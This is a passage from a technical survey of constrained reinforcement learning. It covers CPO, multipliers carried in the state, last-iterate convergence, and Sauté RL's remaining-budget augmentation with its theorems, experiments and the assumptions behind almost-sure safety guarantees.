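A multiplier that carries over from round to round can lag behind the policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead try to keep every policy during training within the average budget. Their algorithm, CPO, samples episodes from the current policy $\pi_k$ and looks for the new policy with the best estimated task performance that satisfies two conditions:

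$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\kappa.$$

The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}$ measures how much more safety cost an action leads to than $\pi_k$ would on average from the same state. The first condition uses it to predict the new policy's cost, but over the states that the old policy visited. The second condition keeps this prediction reasonable by limiting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, to a small trust-region radius $\kappa$.

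Since the prediction can be wrong, the guarantee includes an allowance:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the allowance is about 1.3 at $\gamma=0.9$ but 140 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the budget is 4, an allowance of 140 makes the bound almost useless as a guarantee. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep the average cost within the budget at every step if the first policy is within budget, but the steps would be too small to be practical.

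The version that runs on neural networks makes further approximations. It treats the reward and the cost as linear near the current policy, computes the multiplier from scratch for each update, and shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no nearby policy satisfies it, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. Most of the experiments added a safety margin to the cost: a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

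In simulated running and gathering tasks, CPO kept the average cost close to its limit, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. A four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method roughly satisfied the constraint until it learned to run. Its cost then jumped because the new behaviour needed a higher multiplier than the algorithm could reach in time. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in a simpler task prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. Researchers still build on CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

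### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for some problems no amount of tuning will make the policy settle. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

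As in the two-state example in the background section, no fixed weighting of rewards singles out the best policy. Let a step at the base earn 1 and steps at the two sites earn $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base whenever it can, and it can ignore one site altogether. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. Algorithms that adjust the weights face the same difficulty. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so if only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, several policies must tie at the best multiplier, and some of them may violate the constraint.

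Their remedy is to include the multiplier in the agent's state. During training, the agent practises with many values of $\lambda$ and learns the best behaviour for each. After deployment, the multiplier starts at zero and keeps changing. After every block of steps, the usual update raises it if the agent has fallen short of a requirement and lowers it if the agent has exceeded one. The multiplier thus records past shortfalls and switches the agent between behaviours, none of which would satisfy the constraints alone.

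In the example, the probability of staying at the first site jumped between 0 and 1, but the share of time spent there averaged a third. An ordinary primal-dual method also switched, but much more slowly, because it had to relearn its behaviour each time. In one case the policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier passed 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting trajectories satisfy the constraints with probability one. They assume bounded rewards, a strictly feasible policy and blocks whose average rewards are unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. Their guarantee applies to the average over an infinitely long run, whereas an almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every episode. If a chatbot carried such a multiplier from one conversation to the next, a harmful answer to one user would make it more cautious with later users. The long-run average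 could then be within the limit even though the first user had received a harmful answer.

### Guarantees for the final policy

A developer usually wants to deploy one fixed policy, but most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the developer would draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that a policy drawn this way may violate the constraints badly, because the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. In the example with two actions, the mixture has an average cost of 0.5 in the long run, but the developer would draw a policy that always takes the risky action half the time. Storing every policy also takes a lot of memory, so practitioners deploy the last one, which these proofs do not cover.

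Recent work on "last-iterate convergence" aims to prove guarantees for that last policy. Many of these methods add a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities, which breaks ties between policies. With a bonus of weight $\tau$ in the two-action example, the best probability of the risky action becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

This falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises and equals 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. With $\tau=0.1$ and the same step size of 0.6 that caused the endless switching, the swings roughly halve each round and the policy settles at $p=0.5$.

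*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also obtains last-iterate convergence by regularising the Lagrangian. Lu and colleagues instead add a quadratic penalty on constraint violations. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and violates each constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. The required number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. On simulated control tasks, their method performed about as well as CPO and a standard multiplier method.

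A later paper by the same group, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), combines the entropy bonus with a penalty on large multipliers. This reduces the growth in work to about $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the work by about 11 instead of 64. The method needs only one policy update per multiplier update, but it has to start from a policy that is already close to optimal for the initial multiplier. The proof still needs Slater's condition, and the range in which the algorithm searches for the multiplier widens as the strictly feasible policy's margin shrinks, so a budget just above the lowest achievable average cost is hard to work with. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to agents that learn by exploring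 and use function approximation. In its experiment on a synthetic problem, the regularised method was stable and the unregularised one oscillated more.

For language models, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses a family of training methods that includes Safe RLHF, which uses a multiplier to limit a model's average harm. Its algorithm steadies training by using predictions of the next policy and multiplier in each update. The last policy converges to the optimum if the algorithm can optimise directly over all probability distributions. If the algorithm trains a model's parameters instead, the policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on approximation error and bias.

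A fixed multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of safety cost at every token, whether developers set it in training or while the model generates text, and even if training has converged exactly. It penalizes the next unit of safety cost equally whether an answer has used all of its budget or none of it.

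## Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent can adapt to its past costs only if it can observe how much of its budget it has used. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state and heavily penalize going over budget. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, the safety-augmented MDP, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve without a multiplier. They call the method Sauté RL, from "safety augmented".

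An example adapted from *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) shows why the state should include the remaining budget. At each step, an agent can either stop or collect an item, which has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1. With a budget of 1, it should collect one item and then stop. A memoryless policy can't do this, because the state looks the same before and after the first item. If the policy collects with any positive probability, it will sometimes collect twice, so if the constraint must hold almost surely, it has to stop immediately and earn nothing.

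Under an expected-cost constraint with a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy collects an item with probability 0.53 at each step. It earns 1 on average, but it collects nothing in 47% of episodes and two or more items in 28%. An agent that sees its remaining budget can earn exactly 1 every time by collecting when it has at least 1 left and stopping otherwise.

### Tracking the remaining budget

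After step $t$, the unspent budget is

$$w_t=d-\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k C_{\text{safety}}(s_k,a_k).$$

To update $w_t$, the agent would need to know the time, because a cost at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size. Sootla and colleagues remove this dependence by tracking $z_t=w_{t-1}/\gamma^t$ instead:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{w_{t-1}-\gamma^t C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma^{t+1}}=\frac{z_t-C_{\text{safety}}(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

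The new value depends only on the old value and the current state and action, so the process remains Markov. Here $\gamma$ is the safety discount factor, which can differ from the task's. For a budget of 10 and safety costs of 3, 0, 4 and 2, the remaining budget develops as follows:

| Safety cost | $z$ without discounting | $z$ with $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.78 |
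| 0 | 7 | 8.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.51 |

The discounted costs add up to 7.70, which leaves 2.30 of the original budget. A cost at the next step is multiplied by 0.656, so the agent could incur a cost of up to 3.51 at that step without exceeding the budget, and $z$ is this amount. With discounting, $z$ also grows whenever the agent incurs no cost, which is the loophole for late harm described earlier.

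Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor to 1 in all their experiments with the method. Moghimi and Ávila Pires later compared discounted and undiscounted tracking in their own algorithm and found that discounted tracking performed substantially worse. They suggest that rescaling inflates early costs and so widens the range of values the agent must learn about, but they have no theoretical explanation yet.

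Sootla and colleagues trace the idea of including the remaining budget in the state back to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, which turned a limit on total control effort into an extra state variable for a system with known dynamics. Chow and colleagues used almost the same update for CVaR constraints, but they kept the multiplier, and their variable starts at the threshold $\nu$, which the algorithm is still adjusting. Starting at the budget $d$ instead lets a user change the budget after training by changing the initial state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that McMahan and Zhu's algorithms for anytime constraints also track the accumulated cost.

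### Making overspending expensive

Seeing the budget gives the agent no reason to respect it. The safety-augmented MDP therefore also changes the task cost:

$$\tilde{C}_{\infty}(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}C_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ \infty & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

Since learning algorithms can't work with infinite costs, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large finite penalty $n$ and call the resulting cost $\tilde{C}_n$.

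Safety costs are never negative, so once $z$ falls below zero it stays there, and the agent incurs a penalty of $n$ at every later step. The total penalty therefore depends on when the agent exceeds the budget. In an episode of 200 steps without task discounting, an agent that exceeds it at the start incurs a total penalty of roughly $200n$, while one that exceeds it at the end incurs at most $n$. Task discounting further reduces the penalty for exceeding the budget late.

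### Three theorems

The simplest theorem states that, when transitions and costs are deterministic, the same policies are optimal for the constrained problem, its min-max Lagrangian and the augmented problem with an infinite penalty. Because costs are never negative, staying within the total budget is equivalent to keeping $z_t\ge 0$ at every step. A policy that overspends has infinite cost in the augmented problem, and also in the Lagrangian, where the multiplier can grow without limit. For policies that stay within the budget, both objectives reduce to the original task cost.

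This equivalence does not extend to the dual problem that multiplier algorithms usually solve. Suppose the agent may only use deterministic policies in the earlier choice between two actions with a budget of 0.5. The solution to the min-max problem is then the safe action, with a task cost of 0. The dual problem has a value of −0.5, which no deterministic policy within the budget can achieve.

The theorem for random transitions assumes that the reshaped costs are bounded and nonnegative, that the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for actions given by a list of numbers), and that small changes in the state or action change the distribution of next states only slightly. The costs must also be lower semi-continuous, meaning that they may jump up near a point but not down. Under these assumptions, for any finite $n$, the optimal value function satisfies a Bellman equation:

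$$V_n^*(s,z)=\min_a\Big(\tilde{C}_n(s,z,a)+\gamma_{\text{task}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s',z'}\big[V_n^*(s',z')\big]\Big).$$

An optimal policy therefore needs only the current state and the remaining budget as input. The theorem also states that as $n$ grows, $V_n^*$ rises towards $V_\infty^*$, the optimal value with an infinite penalty.

The proof shows that the augmented process meets the conditions of known results by Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak. For finite $n$, it is an ordinary discounted MDP with bounded costs, and the continuity and compactness assumptions ensure that a best action exists. A larger penalty can only raise a policy's cost, so the optimal values rise with $n$ but never exceed $V_\infty^*$. The same assumptions ensure that they converge to $V_\infty^*$. Sootla and colleagues point out that the limit may not satisfy the Bellman equation without further assumptions.

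The remaining theorem gives the safety guarantee. If an optimal policy for the problem with an infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. If the policy had a positive probability of exceeding the budget, its expected cost would be infinite, so that probability must be zero. Every policy that satisfies the constraint has the same task cost in both problems, so none can do better. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, all expected costs are infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

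### What a finite penalty leaves open

The guarantee applies to an infinite penalty, but agents train with a finite one. Suppose an agent chooses a risk level $a$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the task cost by $a$ and leads to overspending with probability $a^2$. If overspending incurs a single penalty $n$, the agent's expected gain is $a-na^2$, which is highest at $a=1/(2n)$. With $n=200$, the best policy overspends with a probability of 1 in 160,000. A larger penalty reduces this probability, but no finite penalty makes it zero, even though the optimal values converge as the theorem states.

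Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show how quickly the risk falls. They consider episodes of finite length and adjust the penalty at the moment of overspending so that the total, $N$, is the same whenever it happens. Let $\Psi^*$ be the highest expected reward without any constraint and $\bar\Psi$ the highest for a policy that never overspends. The best policy for the penalised problem must do at least as well as $\bar\Psi$, and it can earn at most $\Psi^*$ before penalties, so

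$$\Pr(G>d)\le\frac{\Psi^*-\bar\Psi}{N}.$$

If ignoring the budget could earn an extra reward of 20, a total penalty of 200 limits the probability of overspending to 10%, and a penalty of 20,000 limits it to 0.1%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the best policy in this setting solves a chance-constrained problem. By using a finite flat penalty, the designer therefore accepts some rate of violations, but sets that rate only indirectly.

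Average budgets are easier to enforce with finite penalties. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that P3O, which uses a penalty for such budgets, is exact once the penalty coefficient is large enough, although the practical version relies on sampled estimates.

### The method as an environment wrapper

Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the environment, the program that simulates the task. The learning algorithm interacts with the wrapper as it would with any other environment:

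```
reset():
    s = environment.reset()
    z = 1
    return (s, z)

step(a):
    s, task_cost, safety_cost = environment.step(a)
    z = (z - safety_cost / d) / safety_discount
    if z < 0:
        task_cost = n
    return (s, z), task_cost
```

Dividing the safety cost by $d$ makes $z$ start at 1. Without discounting, $z$ stays between 0 and 1 until the agent overspends. In the example with a budget of 10, its values would be 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A budget of zero would need a different scaling.

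The code above checks $z$ after the step, whereas the formal definition uses its value before the step. Using the earlier value only delays the penalty by one step in a process that never ends, but in an episode that ends, it lets an agent exceed the budget at the last step without a penalty. Checking the new value prevents this, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe the method this way.

The wrapper doesn't change the learning algorithm, so it works with many algorithms. Sootla and colleagues combined it with three standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that learn one (MBPO and PETS). The critic now estimates future cost from both the state and the remaining budget, so it can learn that a position near a hazard is acceptable when most of the budget is left but dangerous when little is left.

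### The 2022 experiments

The experiments used simulated control tasks. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a safety budget of 30. The safety cost was highest when the pendulum was 25 degrees from upright and fell to zero 50 degrees to either side of that angle. In another, it had to balance a double pendulum with a similar safety cost and a budget of 40. A robot arm, the "reacher", had to avoid an unsafe region with a budget of 10. A robot in Safety Gym had to reach a goal near a hazard with a budget of 20.

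Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 episodes, or 25 for PETS. They compared their method with Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms, with CPO and with a CVaR method that limits the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes.

On the pendulum, every evaluation episode of the augmented PPO, TRPO and SAC agents stayed within the budget, while the Lagrangian agents and CPO sometimes exceeded it. The two model-based methods also became safe but lost some task performance. However, 500 episodes can't establish that the probability of exceeding the budget is zero. A policy that exceeds the budget in one of every thousand episodes on average would show no violation in 500 episodes about 61% of the time.

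In the double pendulum task, a budget on average cost allowed Lagrangian TRPO and CPO to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average costs were acceptable, but costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint. Augmented TRPO had the best overall performance on this task.

For the reacher and Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues also report safety costs recorded during training, which allowed a comparison with the PID multiplier:

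| Method | Reacher, mean | Reacher, 99th percentile | Safety Gym (point), mean | Safety Gym (point), 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| PID multiplier | 5.68 | 10.94 | 18.24 | 59.78 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| CVaR method | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |
| Augmented TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

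Only augmented TRPO kept the 99th percentile within the budget on both tasks. Its average task score was slightly lower than the other methods' (2.77 against 2.89 to 2.96 for the point robot). In the final evaluation, most of its episodes scored as well as those of Lagrangian TRPO, but in a few the robot gave up on the task to stay safe.

The Safety Gym comparison provides little evidence about how well the multiplier methods enforce an average budget. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. An agent that ignored safety would therefore already have come close to satisfying an expected-cost constraint, and the multiplier methods hardly needed to change its behaviour.

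Augmented TRPO did not stay within the budget with probability one in Safety Gym either. Sootla and colleagues report that a few evaluation episodes exceeded it. Some of the car robot's training episodes appear to have exceeded it too. Their mean cost was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero, so at most about 1% of episodes incurred any cost. Those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more, above the budget of 20.

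### Changing the budget and removing components

To test whether a policy works with other budgets, Sootla and colleagues trained agents with a budget of 60 and evaluated them with budgets of 40 and 80. The agents performed similarly to those trained for these budgets, but some episodes exceeded the budget. An agent trained on a single budget rarely encounters the start of a task with a different amount left, which may explain these failures. When the researchers instead drew a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode, the policies stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably.

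They also removed one component at a time. Without the reshaped cost, TRPO behaved much as it did without any constraint, even though the state still included the remaining budget. Without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent performed much worse on the task and left much of its budget unused. It had no information about how much budget remained, so it acted cautiously in every episode.

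On the single pendulum, removing the budget from the state made little difference. All evaluation episodes started from nearly the same position, so agents had used similar amounts of the budget at any given time and gained little information from the extra variable. Sootla and colleagues warn that such simple tests can hide the benefit of augmentation.

A further test varied the penalty on the double pendulum, where the main experiments had used $n=200$. Lower task costs are better here:

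| Penalty $n$ | Mean task cost | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | −71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | −79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | −83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | −78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | −76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

The 95th percentile stayed just below the budget of 40 for every penalty, so the penalties differed only in their rarest episodes. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers with high safety costs, as expected from the theory, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced new ones. Sootla and colleagues attribute these to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100,000 at every step forever has a value of 10 million, while ordinary task costs can add up to at most 100. A critic that has to fit both ranges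 can easily get the smaller one wrong. The largest penalty therefore brings the problem closest to the theorem but does not train the safest agent.

### What later work found

A larger test in 2026 gave less favourable results. Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran an existing implementation of the method with PPO on Safety Gymnasium, a newer benchmark suite, with a cost limit of 25. The method's mean cost was below the limit in all six tasks that restrict a robot's speed, but above it in six of the 16 navigation tasks. A mean above the limit implies that some episodes exceeded it, so the agents did not satisfy an almost-sure constraint in those runs. The uncertainty is large because each task had only five training runs. Only one of the six means was above 25 by more than the 95% confidence interval, at 40.0 in a task where a car must press buttons.

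Lagrangian PPO exceeded the limit on average in seven of the same 16 tasks, so it was no safer by this measure. But it earned a higher return (total reward) than the augmented agent in 15 tasks and tied in the other. A method that ends the episode when the agent exceeds its budget did better than the augmented agent in 13 tasks, and its mean cost never exceeded 26. Moghimi and Ávila Pires were promoting a competing method, but they tuned these baselines extensively, and their results for the hardest tasks agree with earlier published ones.

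The tasks may explain part of the difference from 2022. Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the hazard because random placement, which is common in Safety Gym, could make some episodes impossible to solve safely. If even a small share of layouts forces the agent to exceed the cost budget, no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint and the safety theorem does not apply.

The flat penalty is another possible cause. With a budget of 25, the agent receives the same penalty $n$ per step whether its cost is 26 or 100, so once it exceeds the budget it learns little about how to do better. Jiang and colleagues instead make the penalty proportional to the episode's total cost $G$. An episode that exceeds the budget loses $\lambda G$ in reward, and one within the budget loses nothing. They prove that any $\lambda\ge(\Psi^*-\bar\Psi)/(\delta d)$ keeps the probability of exceeding the budget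 at or below $\delta$. For example, if ignoring the budget could add 20 to the reward, $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$ require $\lambda\ge 40$. An infinite coefficient again gives the strict constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires consider this penalty better founded than the flat one, but object that the whole penalty for past costs falls on the single step at which the agent exceeds the budget. The critic then has to learn a sudden jump in value.

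Their own algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps reward and safety cost separate. It learns the distribution of future safety costs and uses a multiplier to penalise the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(G-d,0)]$. The expected excess is zero only if the probability of overspending is zero, so the ideal target is the same almost-sure constraint. In practice, UCP tolerates a small expected excess, partly because there may be no policy that satisfies the ideal target with any margin.

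Tests of UCP's components in one car-driving task, with a budget of 25, support the earlier finding that seeing the budget is not enough:

| Version | Sees remaining budget | What it limits | Episodes over budget | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | No | Average cost | 29.2% | 36.7 |
| Augmentation only | Yes | Average cost | 32.6% | 36.8 |
| Excess penalty, one budget | Yes | Expected excess | 0.7% | 30.1 |
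| Full UCP, many budgets | Yes | Expected excess | 9.4% | 33.3 |

Adding the remaining budget to the state did not reduce overspending when spending was limited only on average. Changing the objective reduced overspending from about a third of episodes to less than 1%, but also lowered the return. Training a single policy for many budgets then raised overspending to 9.4%. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues found that training with random budgets helped, but they compared it with reusing a policy trained for a different budget. The comparison here was with a separate policy trained for each budget, so the two results do not directly conflict. Augmented PPO earned a return of only 9.6 in the same task, but much of UCP's advantage came from its more advanced critic, since UCP earned 36.7 even without augmentation.

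Moghimi and Ávila Pires also address several constraints at once, a case that Sootla and colleagues left open. They give the agent a separate remaining budget, critic and multiplier for each type of cost. In a task with separate costs for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them, an agent with a budget of 15 for each had a return of 14.15 and a total cost of 12.45, compared with 12.5 and 17.2 for their agent with a single combined budget. However, each constraint adds another state variable, and Sootla and colleagues expect larger states to require more training data. They also concede that their method doesn't prevent overspending during training. The budget schedules in their later work reduce such violations but don't eliminate them.

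*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same budget update for agents that learn from recorded data, but restricts their actions instead of using a penalty. For each state and remaining budget, it defines a set of actions that still let the agent stay within the budget, and the policy may choose only from this set. If the agent has identified the set correctly, unsafe actions have a probability of exactly zero, which no finite penalty can guarantee. For language models, Ji and colleagues keep the reshaped cost and track the same rescaled budget while the model generates text.

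## Checking the assumptions behind almost-sure safety

In a safety-augmented MDP, a policy that is optimal under an infinite penalty and has finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one. A designer can rely on this theorem only if its conditions hold for the trained agent. These conditions concern the safety costs, the environment and the training. When one of them fails, training usually still finishes and produces a policy that looks normal, so the designer has to know which conditions to check.

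### Nonnegative and correctly observed costs

If safety costs can be negative, the remaining budget $z$ can recover after the agent has overspent. Suppose the budget is 4 and an episode has costs of 5 and then −2. Without discounting, $z$ goes from 4 to −1 and back up to 1. An infinite penalty would rule this episode out even though its total cost of 3 is within the budget, so the augmented problem would no longer match a limit on the total. With a finite penalty, the agent would be penalized only for the one step where $z$ is negative. Negative costs are easy to detect in a log of the raw costs and, without discounting, also show up as rises in $z$.

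Missed costs are harder to find. The agent calculates $z$ from the costs it observes, so an error at one step carries over to all later ones. In the earlier example with a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 0, 4 and 2, an agent that failed to register the 4 would calculate that it had 5 left when it had only 1. If it then took an action that cost 5, the recorded total would be exactly 10, but the true total would be 14. The agent's records would show no violation, so only a separate measurement of harm could reveal the problem. For language models, the main source of such errors is the learned cost model.

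The agent must also know what an action could cost before taking it. In the safety-augmented MDP, the state and action determine the safety cost exactly. McMahan and Zhu allow random costs, but their agent may take an action only if its highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. With a budget of 5 left, the agent may not take an action that costs 1 in 99% of cases and 6 in the rest.

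### Continuity and boundedness

The continuity, compactness and boundedness assumptions behind the Bellman equation ensure that a best policy exists. Without them, there might not be one. For example, an agent might choose a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, with a task cost of $1-a$ and a safety cost of $a$. If the safety cost had to be strictly below 0.5, there would be no best speed, because 0.499 is better than 0.49 and 0.4999 is better still. The augmented problem avoids this by letting the agent use up its budget exactly. The penalty for exceeding the budget must also be at least as large as any ordinary task cost. Otherwise, an agent could incur less cost by exceeding it.

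Sootla and colleagues call their assumptions mild and note that Gaussian transitions with a continuous mean and variance satisfy the assumption about transitions. But the augmented state includes the remaining budget, so the safety cost has to be continuous too. In their pendulum tasks it is, because the cost falls gradually to zero at the edges of the unsafe range. In their Safety Gym task, the robot incurs a cost at every step inside the hazard and none just outside it, so two almost identical positions on either side of the edge lead to clearly different budgets.

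A jump like this can leave the problem without a best policy, only a sequence of better and better ones that pass ever closer to the hazard. In practice, a trained agent might stay so close to the hazard's edge that a small positioning error incurs a cost. But the jump alone does not make a policy unsafe, because the safety guarantee depends on finite expected cost, not continuity.

The continuity conditions hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions, as in the token-level MDP if answers have a maximum length. Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, so the conditions must be checked for a method that uses hidden states in place of text.

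### Whether any policy can stay within the budget

Continuity says nothing about whether a safe policy exists. Sootla and colleagues give staying in a lane as an example of something an autonomous vehicle should do with probability one. Suppose that a car's position $x_t$ is its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and that wind adds Gaussian noise at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.2^2),\qquad -1\le a_t\le 1.$$

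Let the safety cost be $\max(0,|x_t|-1)$, so the car incurs no cost within a metre of the centre, and let the budget be 1. The mean, the variance and the safety cost are continuous, and the set of actions is compact. With a bounded task cost, the example meets every condition of the Bellman theorem.

Yet no policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint. A car that ends up more than 2 metres from the centre exceeds its budget in one step. The noise can push it that far even if it always steers straight back to the centre, because a Gaussian distribution gives every interval a positive probability. For a car that steers this way, the probability of exceeding 2 metres is about $1.5\times10^{-23}$ per step. Every policy therefore has an infinite expected cost under an infinite penalty, and the safety theorem does not apply.

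If the wind could never move the car by more than half a metre, a car that kept returning to the centre would be safe with probability one. No realistic test would distinguish this bounded wind from a Gaussian one, because a gust ten standard deviations from the mean would never occur. Whether an almost-sure constraint is feasible can therefore depend on an assumption about the extremes of a distribution that data cannot confirm. A designer who believes the wind is Gaussian needs a chance constraint with a tiny permitted violation rate instead.

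Infeasibility is easier to notice when unavoidable violations are common, as with hazards that sometimes block every route. Raising the penalty then reduces violations only to a certain level. A designer can also train an agent solely to stay within the budget. If it still regularly exceeds the budget after thorough training, the budget is probably infeasible.

### A finite penalty in place of an infinite one

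Even if a safe policy exists, an agent trained with a finite penalty may have good reason not to choose it. Suppose that it chooses once between two actions. The safe action has a task cost of 1. The risky action has a task cost of 0 but leads to overspending with probability 0.001. If the agent pays a single penalty of 200 for overspending, the expected costs are:

$$\text{safe: } 1,\qquad \text{risky: } 0+0.001\times 200=0.2.$$

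With the finite penalty, the optimal policy always takes the risky action and exceeds the budget in one episode out of a thousand. Better training would not make this policy safer, because it is already optimal. The safe action is better only if $0.001\,n>1$, or $n>1{,}000$.

The rarer the violation, the larger the penalty has to be:

| Probability of overspending | Penalty must exceed | Chance of no overspending in 1,000 tries |
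|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

With finitely many states, actions and steps, some finite penalty is always large enough. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so among those that can overspend, the lowest probability of doing so is above zero. But the designer would need to know that probability to choose the penalty, and it may be the probability of an event that nobody has observed.

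A huge penalty can make training worse. In the double-pendulum experiment, penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced outliers. Task costs there were on the same scale as in this example, so a penalty large enough to deter a risk of one in 100,000 would fall in the range where Sootla and colleagues had trouble. The comparison is rough, because their agent incurred the penalty at every step after exceeding its budget, rather than only once. They also found the method harder to use in Safety Gym, where ordinary task costs are close to zero by design.

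Castellano and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty leaves the expected cost undefined when an unsafe event has probability zero, because the calculation multiplies zero by infinity. They instead calculate each policy's value for a finite penalty and then let the penalty grow. This ranks policies correctly because each policy stays fixed as the penalty grows. Training searches for the best policy at a fixed penalty, so it can still produce one that takes small risks.

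### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. Under an infinite penalty, this would affect only task performance, since even a poor policy is safe if its expected cost is finite. Under a finite penalty, it can also affect safety. With $n=2{,}000$ in the example above, the safe action has an expected cost of 1 and the risky action 2. A policy that takes the risky action 10% of the time has an expected cost of 1.1, only 0.1 above the optimum, but it exceeds the budget in one episode out of 10,000.

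An agent may also fail to discover the risk. As the table shows, it could try the risky action 1,000 times and still have a 37% chance of never overspending. If it never overspent, its critic would estimate the action's cost as 0, which is lower than the safe action's cost of 1. A larger penalty would not help, because the agent would never have received it. The average cost during training would be low, and only a count of overspent episodes over a much longer test could reveal the risk.

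### Learning which actions are unsafe

Castellano and colleagues avoid the choice of a penalty by learning about safety separately from reward. From their damage signal $D$ (1 for an unsafe step, 0 otherwise), the agent learns a barrier function $B(s,a)$ with only two possible values. In its ideal form, the function is 0 if the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and then remain safe with certainty, and $-\infty$ if it can't. All values start at 0, and after each step the agent applies the update

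$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\log(1-D)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

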